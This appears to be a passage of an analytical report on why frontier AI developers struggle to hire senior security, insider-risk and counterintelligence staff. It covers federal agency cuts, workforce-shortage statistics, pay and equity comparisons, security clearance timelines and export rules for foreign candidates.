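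It is much less clear that AI developers gained from this. None of the recruits and advisers named above came from CISA, and much of its staff's work had little to do with catching spies in a company's network. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers who worked to keep elections secure. Some of them may have relevant skills, but the number of departures is of little help in estimating how many do.

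Cuts elsewhere may not have released many people from government. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shrank in June 2026, staff on loan from other agencies appear to have returned to those agencies and so remained in government, according to *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA matters more for this kind of experience, but the evidence about it is thin. The agency is setting up five new organisations, including ones for AI, China and cybersecurity, and each needs a director. Francis (2026), in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, quotes a former official who told the Washington Post, "They are begging people to come back, especially leaders." This is one unnamed person's account, and the new posts would have created a need for leaders even if nobody had left. Still,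 it suggests that the NSA and AI developers now want some of the same people, and the NSA has to compete for them while paying government salaries.

The government has been slow to replace the staff it lost. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people, less than a third of the number who left. In September 2026, about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Greig reports that the Democratic lawmakers who asked for an investigation wrote that little is known about how CISA has replaced the knowledge it lost. Those who left include David Stern, who had been the driving force behind the agency's ransomware warnings.

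AI developers benefit when these agencies stay strong, because reaching SL5 will probably require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the strictest protection for algorithmic insights might also require government help. A developer that hires an agency's best people gains their experience immediately but leaves the agency with fewer people who could provide that help.

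## Does the general shortage of cybersecurity workers explain the problem?

Experienced cybersecurity workers are hard to hire across the whole market, and this affects AI developers as well as banks and hospitals. For years the industry has put the total shortfall of workers in the millions, but much of that figure consists of jobs that no employer has the money to create, so it doesn't explain why AI developers struggle to fill the posts they have.

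### The published figures

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, a non-profit membership organisation for security professionals that surveys the profession every year. In 2024 it estimated that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that organisations needed 10.2 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need*. That left a gap of about 4.8 million workers (the figures are rounded), 19% more than the year before.

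ISC2 has since stopped estimating the gap. Its latest study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), leaves the figure out because respondents had come to see missing skills as a bigger problem than missing people. Of the 16,029 people surveyed, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who thought their team was the right size rose from 30% to 34%.

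US figures usually come from CyberSeek, a joint project of a federal standards agency, the data company Lightcast and CompTIA, a company that trains and certifies IT workers. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reports 514,359 job listings in the year to April 2025, 12% more than in the year before. This is a total for the whole year, so if each listing stayed up for two months, only about 86,000 would be open at any one time.

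CompTIA also gives a "supply-demand ratio" of 74%, which compares the whole workforce with all the jobs, including filled ones. When the ratio stood at 69%, WRAL TechWire explained it as 69 workers for every 100 job openings. With the 663,434 openings counted in the same release, that would mean a gap of only about 206,000 workers, but the release gave a gap of 466,225. The numbers fit if employers wanted about 1.5 million workers in total and already had roughly a million.

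More recent counts of job adverts disagree about whether demand is rising or falling. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 US adverts in the first nine months of 2026, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years it covers. But 2025 was an unusually strong year, and *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) puts the fall since 2024 at only about 4%. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found that demand across the G7 countries grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026 compared with a year earlier. The CyberSN and Consortium counts cover different sets of countries and share only three months, so both may be correct.

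Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* cites the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which relies on a survey. Like ISC2's study, the WEF report is better evidence of what people in the field think than of how many jobs are unfilled.

### How a gap can grow while vacancies disappear

ISC2 calculated the cybersecurity workforce gap by subtracting the number of professionals already working from the number that survey participants said their organisations needed to secure themselves properly. The gap could therefore include people whose salaries nobody had approved, unlike a count of funded vacancies, which are jobs that an employer has agreed to pay for and is trying to fill.

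Suppose ten companies each employ 20 security workers, and each says in a survey that it would need 30 to be properly secure. The workforce gap measured by the survey is 100 workers. But each company has the budget for only 21, so there are ten vacancies in total. If 40 qualified unemployed people apply, 30 of them will stay unemployed despite the measured gap.

If every company then cuts its budget to 19 posts, ten people lose their jobs and all the vacancies disappear. But the gap rises to 110, because the companies still say they need 30 workers each.

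Something similar seems to have happened in 2024, when the gap grew by 19%. The workforce grew by just 0.1% that year, after 8.7% the year before, and respondents blamed short-staffed teams on a lack of budget, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*.

Critics of the shortage explanation point to the experience of job seekers. Only 9.5% of the job adverts that CyberSN counted were for entry-level roles, and the share was 7.3% in adverts for the engineers and analysts who run security controls. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze at their organisation in the past year, 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs in the security team. One in six regretted entering the field, given the state of the job market.

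Some job adverts also ask for too much. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that the AI Workforce Consortium found signs that employers want advanced AI skills even in entry-level recruits. Rodney Petersen, who directs the government's part of CyberSeek, used the 2025 data release to urge employers to offer "realistic entry-level opportunities".

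The organisations behind the surveys can reasonably reply that an employer who can't afford enough defenders is still short of them. In ISC2's survey, 72% of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach. When asked what caused their skills needs, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, and 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* reports that employers generally think well of their entry-level recruits but struggle to find candidates who combine technical knowledge with real-world experience.

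This reply supports using the gap as a rough measure of how poorly defended organisations feel, but not as a measure of how hard it is to hire. Only difficulty in hiring could explain unfilled posts at an AI developer. By the time OpenAI or Anthropic advertises a job, someone has already approved the salary, so the most common obstacle elsewhere, a lack of budget, no longer applies.

### Which posts take longest to fill

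For its *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026), the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed employers about hiring. The institute asked which level of seniority was hardest to recruit and how long posts at each level usually took to fill. Of the 947 respondents, 72% were security leaders.

| Level (years of experience) | Respondents who find it the hardest to recruit | Respondents whose posts take six months or longer to fill |
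|---|---|---|
| Entry (0–2) | 4% | 10% |
| Junior (2–5) | 6% | 20% |
| Mid-level (5–10) | 23% | 33% |
| Senior (10–15) | 22% | 55% |
| Expert (15+) | 27% | 52% |

The remaining 18% found all levels equally difficult. The expert row understates the wait because 23% of respondents had never hired at that level and had no delay to report.

By these figures, Anthropic's roughly seven-month search for a threat intelligence engineer would be unremarkable for a senior post at an ordinary company. Even OpenAI's sixteen-month search for a senior investigator would not be extraordinary, since 22% of respondents said their senior posts usually took a year or more to fill. Slow searches at AI developers may just be typical of senior hiring in this profession.

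But slow hiring has causes other than a lack of candidates. In the same survey, 46% of respondents listed salary among their main hiring challenges, 42% listed unqualified candidates, and 31% listed the length of their own hiring process. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% chose budget and only 17% chose a lack of qualified candidates. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in concluding that existing staff need more skills, but these answers came from employers.

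Demand may also be moving towards senior people. SC Media reports that senior-titled roles in the G7 grew by 65% while junior ones grew by 5.9%. The 65% figure is hard to reconcile with total growth of 9.5% unless very few adverts carry a senior title or the figure refers to a narrower group of jobs.

### The part of the market AI developers use

Most cybersecurity vacancies have little to do with protecting model weights. Governance, risk and compliance staff, who track risks and answer to auditors and regulators, account for 14.8% of the adverts in CyberSN's count, up from 9.4% in 2023. A surplus or shortage of these staff makes almost no difference to a company looking for someone who can detect spies. People who respond to intrusions account for 3.6% of the adverts. In CyberSeek's older data, the category closest to the investigator posts at OpenAI and Anthropic had 19,525 listings, fewer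 than 4% of the total.

The developers also need very few workers relative to the size of this market. Anthropic's 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 compare with more than 235,000 adverts nationwide. If any cybersecurity worker would do, a company hiring so few people could fill its posts even in a severe shortage by offering slightly more than other employers.

Developers can probably hire more easily from the general market in some specialities than they could before. Zorz reports that adverts for penetration testers, who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half in a year. In ISC2's survey, 33% of respondents in cloud services and 31% in hardware and software development reported security layoffs. People in these industries learn to defend very large computing systems, but the survey doesn't show how senior the laid-off staff were. A typical penetration tester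 may also be much less skilled than the zero-day hunter that RAND wants on a security team.

Competition is growing for people who understand both security and machine learning. Adverts for AI security engineers more than tripled in a year, though to only about 2,400. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that Rob T. Lee, its chief of research, found more than 2,500 such adverts on job platforms in March 2026. A later SANS project screened 10,643 security adverts and read the relevant ones individually. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) summarises the result as demand for "hundreds" of specialists. Job platforms often carry the same advert several times, so "hundreds" is probably closer to the number of real openings.

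Much of this hiring is for existing jobs with new duties. The SANS Institute identified ten AI security roles in September 2026. Employers were advertising four of them under distinct titles, five were existing security jobs with AI work added, and one had no title yet. Most of these employers want to secure AI products that they use or sell, and few have frontier model weights to protect from a foreign state. But they may well want the same people as AI developers, such as engineers who can review a change to machine-learning code and recognise that it leaks data. The field is so small that even a few hundred openings could matter.

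The general shortage explains why a senior search may take most of a year and why engineers with both skills are in demand. It doesn't explain why AI developers would struggle more than other employers, who face the same slow market, often with less money. If AI developers do struggle more, the likelier reasons are the narrow experience they ask for and the conditions of the jobs.

### Will today's junior hiring reduce the senior supply?

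Security workers who will have ten years' experience in 2036 are starting their careers about now. The SANS figures show that junior posts are not going unfilled in large numbers, but there is concern that employers offer too few of them and that AI tools will take over the work from which beginners learn. James Lyne, chief executive of SANS, warned that if too few people learn the foundations, "we won't have seniors and experts later."

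Junior analysts traditionally learn to recognise what is unusual by working through alerts, investigating routine incidents and sorting reports about attackers. The SANS report describes AI as reducing these roles, with security analysts affected at 32% of organisations, threat intelligence analysts at 26% and incident responders at 22%. But the chart with these percentages is labelled as showing where AI changes the "task composition" of jobs, which could mean that the same people do different work. Only 16% of respondents said that AI had reduced headcount. SANS calls the disruption of the junior pipeline "an emerging hypothesis", and its data don't support a much stronger claim.

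Suppose employers hire 1,000 beginners a year, one in ten becomes a senior specialist after ten years, and each specialist then works for another twenty. The profession has 2,000 senior specialists at any time. If employers hire only 700 beginners a year for three years, the number of specialists eventually falls by 90, or 4.5%. If the cut lasts ten years, it falls by 300, or 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a brief cut in hiring does little lasting damage and that a long one is hard to repair, since employers can't go back and hire the missing beginners.

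AI could also change the one-in-ten figure. A beginner who no longer sorts thousands of false alarms might spend the time on real intrusions and become senior sooner. Or the beginner might get the answer from the AI tool each time and never learn to judge when it is wrong. Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft, interviewed for a SANS case study, sees the risk as employers using AI to automate the steps by which people develop instead of speeding up those steps. No survey has yet followed a group of juniors long enough to show which is happening.

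For AI developers, the effect would differ by role. Intelligence agencies train their own recruits, so the supply of former state hackers and spy-catchers depends more on government hiring than on junior jobs in companies. Detection and response staff often come up through the analyst jobs that AI is changing. These changes can't have caused the current hiring difficulty, because people with ten years' experience today started around 2016, long before AI tools could do an analyst's work. A forecast for 2036 also depends on the assumption that companies will still need people for senior work, which is far from certain if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

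## Can AI developers outbid technology companies and finance?

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to compete for senior security staff on pay, and they already pay security staff more than most organisations do. They find it harder to outbid large technology companies, which pay partly in valuable shares, and trading firms, which pay large cash bonuses.

### The pay on offer

Most counterintelligence jobs at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia pay salaries of $200,000 to $500,000, according to the Revelio Labs data that Ma reports. The companies' own adverts fit that range. California, New York and Washington State require employers to advertise a salary range but not the value of any shares that come with the job, so the adverts show little beyond the salary, even when the shares are worth more.

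| Post | Salary | Bonus | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator (2026) | $230,400–$500,000 | Reported | Yes, value not given |
| OpenAI, insider threat engineer (2026) | $266,000–$385,000 | For eligible staff | Yes, value not given |
| OpenAI, insider risk investigator (probably 2024) | $225,000–$275,000 | Not mentioned | Yes, value not given |
| Anthropic, threat intelligence engineer (2026) | $320,000–$405,000 | Possible | Yes, value not given |
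| Anthropic, detection and response engineer | $300,000–$405,000 | Possible | Yes, value not given |
| xAI, detection and response engineer | $200,000–$340,000 | Not shown | Not shown |
| xAI, senior security analyst | $140,000–$180,000 | Not shown | Not shown |
| US civil servant at the top of the main federal pay scale | Just under $200,000 | Small | None |
| Median US security chief (2026) | $397,000 in total | In the total | In the total |
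| Top corporate security chiefs | $1 million–$4 million in total | In the total | In the total |

OpenAI's pay range for the senior investigator is very wide. A listing for the same post in San Francisco only starts at $383,000, so the $230,400 figure probably applies to another city or a more junior grade.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an insider-risk investigator in 2024. A copy of OpenAI's advert for that job gives the same maximum but a minimum of $225,000. OpenAI's top salary for an investigator has nearly doubled since then, but the senior post requires far more experience, so any company would pay much of that increase for a more senior person.

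Anthropic raised the pay range for its insider risk investigators, but OpenAI's range for engineers who detect insider threats seems to have fallen. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Risk Detection and Response*, which appears to date from 2025, offered $325,000 to $405,000. Its more recent *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* offers $266,000 to $385,000. OpenAI may have lowered the minimum to include less experienced engineers, but a company desperate to outbid its rivals would not normally lower the maximum as well.

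Pay also varies widely among AI developers. The job board that carried the OpenAI investigator advert listed a detection and response engineer at xAI for $200,000 to $340,000, and one at Anthropic for $300,000 to $405,000. Unless xAI makes up the difference in shares, it may have trouble hiring simply because it offers less.

Outside the AI industry, pay is usually lower. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) puts the median total pay of US chief information security officers, who run security for a whole organisation, at $397,000. An Anthropic threat intelligence engineer at the top of the range earns more than that in salary alone. Other employers are not raising pay quickly to keep their security chiefs either, as only 30% of routine increases exceeded 5%. Chiefs who oversaw all seven AI security functions in the survey were twice as likely to get a rise of more than 10%.

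A small group at the top earns well above the median. Huxiu reports that security chiefs at leading companies earn $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares, but it doesn't name the companies or say where the figure comes from. That range is plausible for a very large company, and it is the relevant comparison if a developer wants to hire someone who already runs security at one.

Anthropic, at least, could afford to hire senior security staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's stock market filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Paying each of its 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 an extra $1 million a year would cost $33 million, or about 0.025 per cent of that cash. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it has other uses for the cash, but security salaries are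 tiny compared with either sum.

### How shares change the comparison

Companies usually give employees shares in one of two forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over one share at a later date, so it is worth whatever the share is worth on that day. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth something only if the market price rises above the fixed price. Both normally vest, meaning they become the employee's property gradually, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early usually loses whatever has not yet vested.

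Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares to investors at $83, and the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Suppose it hired an engineer that evening on a salary of $360,000, near the middle of the range for threat intelligence, plus 10,000 stock units (a number invented for this example) that vest evenly over four years. The engineer would receive 2,500 shares a year, and their value would depend on the share price.

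| Share price after the engineer joins | Value of shares received each year | Total with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Halves to $48.59 | $121,000 | $481,000 |
| Stays at $97.17 | $243,000 | $603,000 |
| Doubles to $194.34 | $486,000 | $846,000 |

Suppose a trading firm offers the same engineer $600,000 a year in cash. The two offers are nearly equal if Anthropic's share price doesn't move. If the price is equally likely to halve or double, Anthropic's offer is worth $664,000 a year on average. But an engineer with a mortgage might still take the cash, because they would earn $119,000 a year less at Anthropic if the price halved. Anthropic's offer is worth more to an engineer with savings, who can afford that risk.

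The share price can move a lot within a day. If Anthropic had used the opening price to calculate a $1 million grant, the grant would have been worth about $871,000 by the evening. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the major US stock indexes also fell that day, to seven-month lows, on worries about AI.

A fall in AI share prices hurts existing staff more than recruits. A company that sets grants in dollars gives recruits more shares when the price is low, but employees who joined at a higher price keep the same number of shares, which are now worth less. This makes those employees easier for a rival to poach, because their unvested shares cost less to replace.

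#### Joining early and joining late

Anthropic's listing made many of its employees rich. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million. Candidates who read that may overestimate what they would gain by joining now.

Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Someone with 10,000 options at that price had a gain of about $943,000 when the first day of trading ended at $97.17 a share, and would still have a gain of about $457,000 if the share price halved. A recruit with 10,000 options to buy shares at $97.17 gains nothing unless the share price rises above that.

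The closing price was about 33 times the average option price. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the close, so for a recruit's shares to grow as much, the company would have to be worth more than $40 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. The shares can still do well, but they are now closer to ordinary pay than to a small chance of a huge gain.

Until recently, joining late was not much of a disadvantage. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), and about 5,300 in September 2026. Most staff had therefore been there for less than two years, yet IANS cites an estimate that about 96% were millionaires on paper after the listing. Security staff hired in 2025 probably did very well, which may make the next recruits feel they have missed out.

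#### Listed and private shares

An Anthropic employee can look up the share price and, within limits, sell shares. Companies often ban staff from selling for several months after a listing, but IANS reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day.

Stan reports that OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Investors set a price for its shares when they invest, but employees can generally sell only when the company arranges a sale. A sensible candidate will value these shares below that price, though how far below depends on the person. If the engineer in the example values each dollar of private shares at 70 cents, OpenAI has to offer $347,000 of them a year to match $243,000 of Anthropic's.

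OpenAI can argue that its listing is near and its staff could then do as well as Anthropic's. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. But Anthropic's listing also gave candidates a reason for caution. The company's value ended up far below the $2 trillion people had originally expected, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. A private company's stated value can also turn out to be too high, and its employees may not be able to sell their shares before it falls.

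### What money does not settle

Location excludes some candidates before they discuss pay. Many people with intelligence experience live around Washington, where the agencies and their contractors are. OpenAI's senior investigator can work there, but OpenAI advertises the job as on-site. Its global detection and response lead has to choose between San Francisco, New York and Seattle, so a candidate from Washington would have to move. Some other jobs are more flexible. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job can be done remotely within the United States, and Anthropic expects most staff in the office only a quarter of the time.

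Some of this work is hard to do from home. An investigator who interviews employees and examines hardware needs to be in the building, and someone who handles the most sensitive systems may have to work in a secure room. Developers that tighten their security may therefore have to offer less remote work to the people they find hardest to hire. The hours are also a problem, because intruders often work at night. In a small team that covers every hour of the week, each person is often on call and loses sleep, whatever their salary.

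The work itself attracts some people. In an advert for a threat intelligence job, Anthropic describes itself as one of the world's most interesting targets for state attackers, and promises a small team and broad freedom to shape the job. For someone who has spent years tracking one country's hackers, such a job may be worth more than another $50,000 from a bank. Anthropic also offers to match some donations of shares, which should appeal to people who join for the mission and plan to give money away.

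Some security specialists don't want to help build frontier AI. Anthropic's own prospectus warns that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, as Tangermann reports, and protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market listing. A specialist who believes the warning may still think it useful to keep powerful models away from spies and criminals if those models are coming anyway. But one who wants the developer to stop may not want to work there, because good security also helps it carry on.

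Candidates may also doubt that the company will listen to them. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees were not surprised when the company found the recording device. Huxiu recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, but he says the real motive was political. Whichever account is correct, the dispute may make candidates wonder how the company treats people who report security problems.

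The same article quotes a security headhunter who says that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they please. This is a general complaint about companies, not a finding about AI developers, but an experienced candidate has probably met the problem before. Some would turn down a large salary if they would be held responsible for a breach they had no power to prevent.

An insider risk investigator also has to investigate colleagues. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 after its security team opened their personal phones during a leak investigation. The three deny leaking, while OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. An engineer who joined to build detection systems may hate investigating colleagues, even though a former FBI agent may see it as ordinary work.

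Security staff also face scrutiny. Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the camera company Verkada, recommends financial checks, social media reviews and sometimes lie-detector tests for staff at companies that matter to national security. People from intelligence agencies have already been through such checks and may not mind them. The checks are more likely to put off engineers from ordinary technology companies, where employers rarely ask about personal debts.

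#### Personal risk after a breach

A security chief can be prosecuted or sued over a breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data from the company. A judge sentenced him to probation. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what they had told investors about the company's security, but it dropped the case in 2025.

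Sullivan was convicted of hiding a breach, not of failing to prevent one, so an honest security chief has less to fear than someone reading the headlines might think. But even a case that the government eventually drops can occupy a security chief for two years. The legal risk is greater at a listed company, because investors may sue over what the company told them. A developer can reduce this risk by promising to pay legal costs and buying insurance, but it can do less to protect the security chief's reputation. Whoever is in charge of security when a state steals a frontier model will probably have to explain the theft in later job interviews.

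#### Pay within the same company

People also compare their pay with their colleagues'. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get anything like that, but a $400,000 offer looks less attractive to a security engineer hired to protect the work of people who earn many times as much.

The gap can also appear in less glamorous jobs. The job board that carried OpenAI's investigator advert also listed a job at Anthropic selling to cybersecurity companies, for $360,000 to $435,000. The top of that range was $30,000 above the maximum salary for the engineers who detect and respond to attacks on Anthropic itself, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because Anthropic's ranges for sales jobs include commission.

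A developer could easily afford to close these gaps for a few dozen security staff, but it might find the raises harder to justify to its other employees. An extra $1 million a year for 33 security staff would cost $33 million. If all 5,300 Anthropic employees demanded the same raise, it would cost $5.3 billion. The risk of such demands is a valid reason to keep salaries in line across a company, even when one group is scarce. This reason is weaker for AI developers than for most employers because they already make pay exceptions for researchers.

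### Rivals that can match the offer

Pay does not stop developers from hiring government staff. OpenAI's starting pay for insider threat engineers is about a third above the top of the main federal pay scale, excluding any shares. Some agencies can pay cyber specialists more than that scale allows, but they cannot offer shares. Anthropic offers $300,000 to $320,000 for a threat-related post where a Top Secret clearance is an advantage but not a requirement. Officials who turn down such offers probably care more about the mission, a pension or staying near home.

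Shares can even make a developer's offer less attractive to candidates who hope to return to government. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) warns that stock options and similar holdings can create conflicts of interest for people who enter government service. Someone returning to an agency might have to sell their shares first or stay out of decisions that affect the company. Cash causes fewer problems, so a smaller package with a higher salary might work better for this group.

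Pay is also not much of an obstacle when AI developers hire engineers and investigators from ordinary companies, including most banks. OpenAI or Anthropic can offer them more than their current bosses earn. Pay becomes an obstacle when a developer wants to hire the head of a very large security team. If Huxiu's range is right, an advertised salary of $500,000 would be a large pay cut for that person, and the developer would have to make up the difference in shares.

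Large technology companies are closer rivals, but the comparison is rougher because few of their security staff's full pay packages are public. On sites where employees report their own pay, experienced engineers at Google and Meta commonly reported totals above $500,000 in 2025, though most don't work in security. Anthropic's salary plus a decent grant of shares would total roughly the same. Google's and Microsoft's shares are easier to sell than OpenAI's, and less likely to lose half their value than a young AI company's.

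The biggest difficulty may be the unvested shares that a candidate would leave behind. Suppose a senior engineer at Google has $900,000 of shares that will vest over the next three years. If a developer offers only the same annual pay, the engineer would lose $900,000 by moving, so the developer has to replace the shares or wait for them to vest. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to replace them. Google DeepMind may not need to, because someone who moves there from another part of Google would normally keep their shares.

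Trading firms are the employers most likely to outbid AI developers in cash. They make a lot of money per employee, pay large bonuses and have valuable secrets of their own to protect. Their security engineers probably earn far less than their traders, though, so the famous pay packages in finance are a poor guide to security pay. AI developers have shown that they can compete when they want to. Zero G Talent's *Defense tech startups are outbidding Big Tech for AI engineers*, a recruiter's blog post and so not a strong source, claims that they offer junior and mid-level traders $1.5 million to $3 million, including shares. A developer that would pay that for a trader with no AI experience could pay it for someone who has caught spies. A candidate who wants certainty will still prefer the trading firm, unless the developer pays more of the package in cash.

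A former intelligence officer may also prefer to start a company. Bloomberg Government's *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom* (2026) describes several who have, including Brian Carbaugh, a former CIA officer who co-founded and runs the data analytics company Andesite in Virginia. A founder owns a much larger share of a much smaller company and answers to fewer people. Most of these startups never make their founders rich, but for someone who wants that ownership and independence, no advertised salary at OpenAI or Anthropic is an adequate substitute.

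The developers also bid against each other. If Anthropic hires an investigator from OpenAI by paying more, the two companies together have no more investigators than before. Higher pay increases the developers' total only when it attracts people from outside these companies. The largest untapped source is government, and the developers already offer far more than government pays.

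## How do clearances and nationality rules narrow the choice?

Recruits from government often have a security clearance, which is a government's permission for an individual to see classified information. AI developers value clearances but can't grant them, and normally only US citizens can hold one. Other rules limit which foreigners a developer can employ and what technology it can show them. These rules exclude people from fewer security jobs than one might expect, because most of the work of protecting model weights involves nothing classified.

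### How someone gets a US clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. When a government agency wants a company to do classified work, the agency, or a contractor that already does such work, sponsors the company for a facility clearance. This allows the company to take on classified work and sponsor its staff for their own clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks who owns and controls the company, clears its senior managers, and requires it to appoint a facility security officer to run its security programme.

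The company can then sponsor an employee, or someone who has accepted a job offer, if that person needs classified information for a particular contract. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators look into: finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some candidates also take a lie-detector test. Investigators report their findings to officials called adjudicators, who decide whether to grant the clearance.

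A person who leaves classified work loses access at once. For about two years, a new sponsor can usually restore the clearance, but after that the person generally needs a new investigation. An NSA hacker who moved to an uncleared job at an AI developer in August 2025 would have until about August 2027 to find another sponsor.

Around 2019, when the US government last published detailed counts, a little over four million people were eligible to see classified information, more than a million of them at the Top Secret level. Most cleared people are soldiers, officials, engineers and support staff who have never tracked foreign hackers, so a clearance is weak evidence that someone can do the job.

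The wait for a new clearance is long. The figures below are for company employees applying for the first time in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). ClearanceJobs reported them from a meeting of a government advisory committee.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision by adjudicators | 117 days | 126 days |
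| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigators have finished. Two quarters earlier, the totals were 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), so the process had slowed, especially for Secret clearances.

The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gives much lower official figures, but they cover only the investigation and include all of DCSA's cases, not just those from companies. It reports that investigations took an average of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in more than a decade. In *DCSA Processing Times*, Ashley Jones counts five measures of processing time that cover different parts of the process, and finds that the government changed one quarter's Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it.

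The underlying data are also poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. The standard averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many people with relatives abroad. A developer that sponsors a specialist for a Top Secret clearance today should plan for about eight months, or longer if the specialist has lived overseas.

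### Why developers want cleared staff anyway

The government classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, so model weights that a developer trains for its own business are not normally classified, however much damage their theft would do. The developer therefore can't sponsor an engineer for a security clearance just because the engineer guards those weights. It needs a classified contract, and even then it can sponsor only the people who need classified information to carry out that contract.

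Developers still have good reasons to want cleared staff, including access to warnings. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular developer but be unable to tell anyone there who lacks a clearance. Even one cleared employee helps, though less than it might seem. If an agency tells a cleared manager that spies have tampered with a supplier's network cards, the manager may not be allowed to tell the purchasing team why it should stop buying them, or to tell the threat hunters what to look for in the cards already installed.

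Developers also need cleared staff for government business. Gekker and colleagues point out that a developer can't bid for classified contracts without cleared people and a facility clearance. This work has little to do with protecting the weights, but it draws on some of the same people, because a cleared engineer who is installing a model on a military network isn't available to defend the developer's own network.

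A clearance also proves that someone has been through vetting that a private company could not carry out. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, but they don't show whether a candidate is deep in debt or regularly meets a foreign intelligence officer. This is why OpenAI counts a clearance in an investigator's favour even though the post doesn't require one.

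The government could offer some of this vetting without issuing clearances. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or only checking them for selected risks, such as ties to foreign intelligence. The experts they consulted ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, but did not place it among the ten most important.

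In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, which put the deadline in early October. Their help to companies "may include" threat intelligence and assistance with personnel vetting, so the agencies are allowed to help vet developers' staff but don't have to.

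### The rules for foreign candidates

A foreign specialist can be free to take a job at an AI developer but unable to get an American clearance, and a British or Israeli clearance doesn't count as one. Non-citizens with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to classified information, but only for specific work and below the Top Secret level.

Export law is less restrictive, because it treats permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum much like citizens. Showing controlled technology to any other foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries but none covers Chinese nationals. Where no exception applies, the developer needs a licence for each person and must keep them away from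 the controlled work until the licence arrives.

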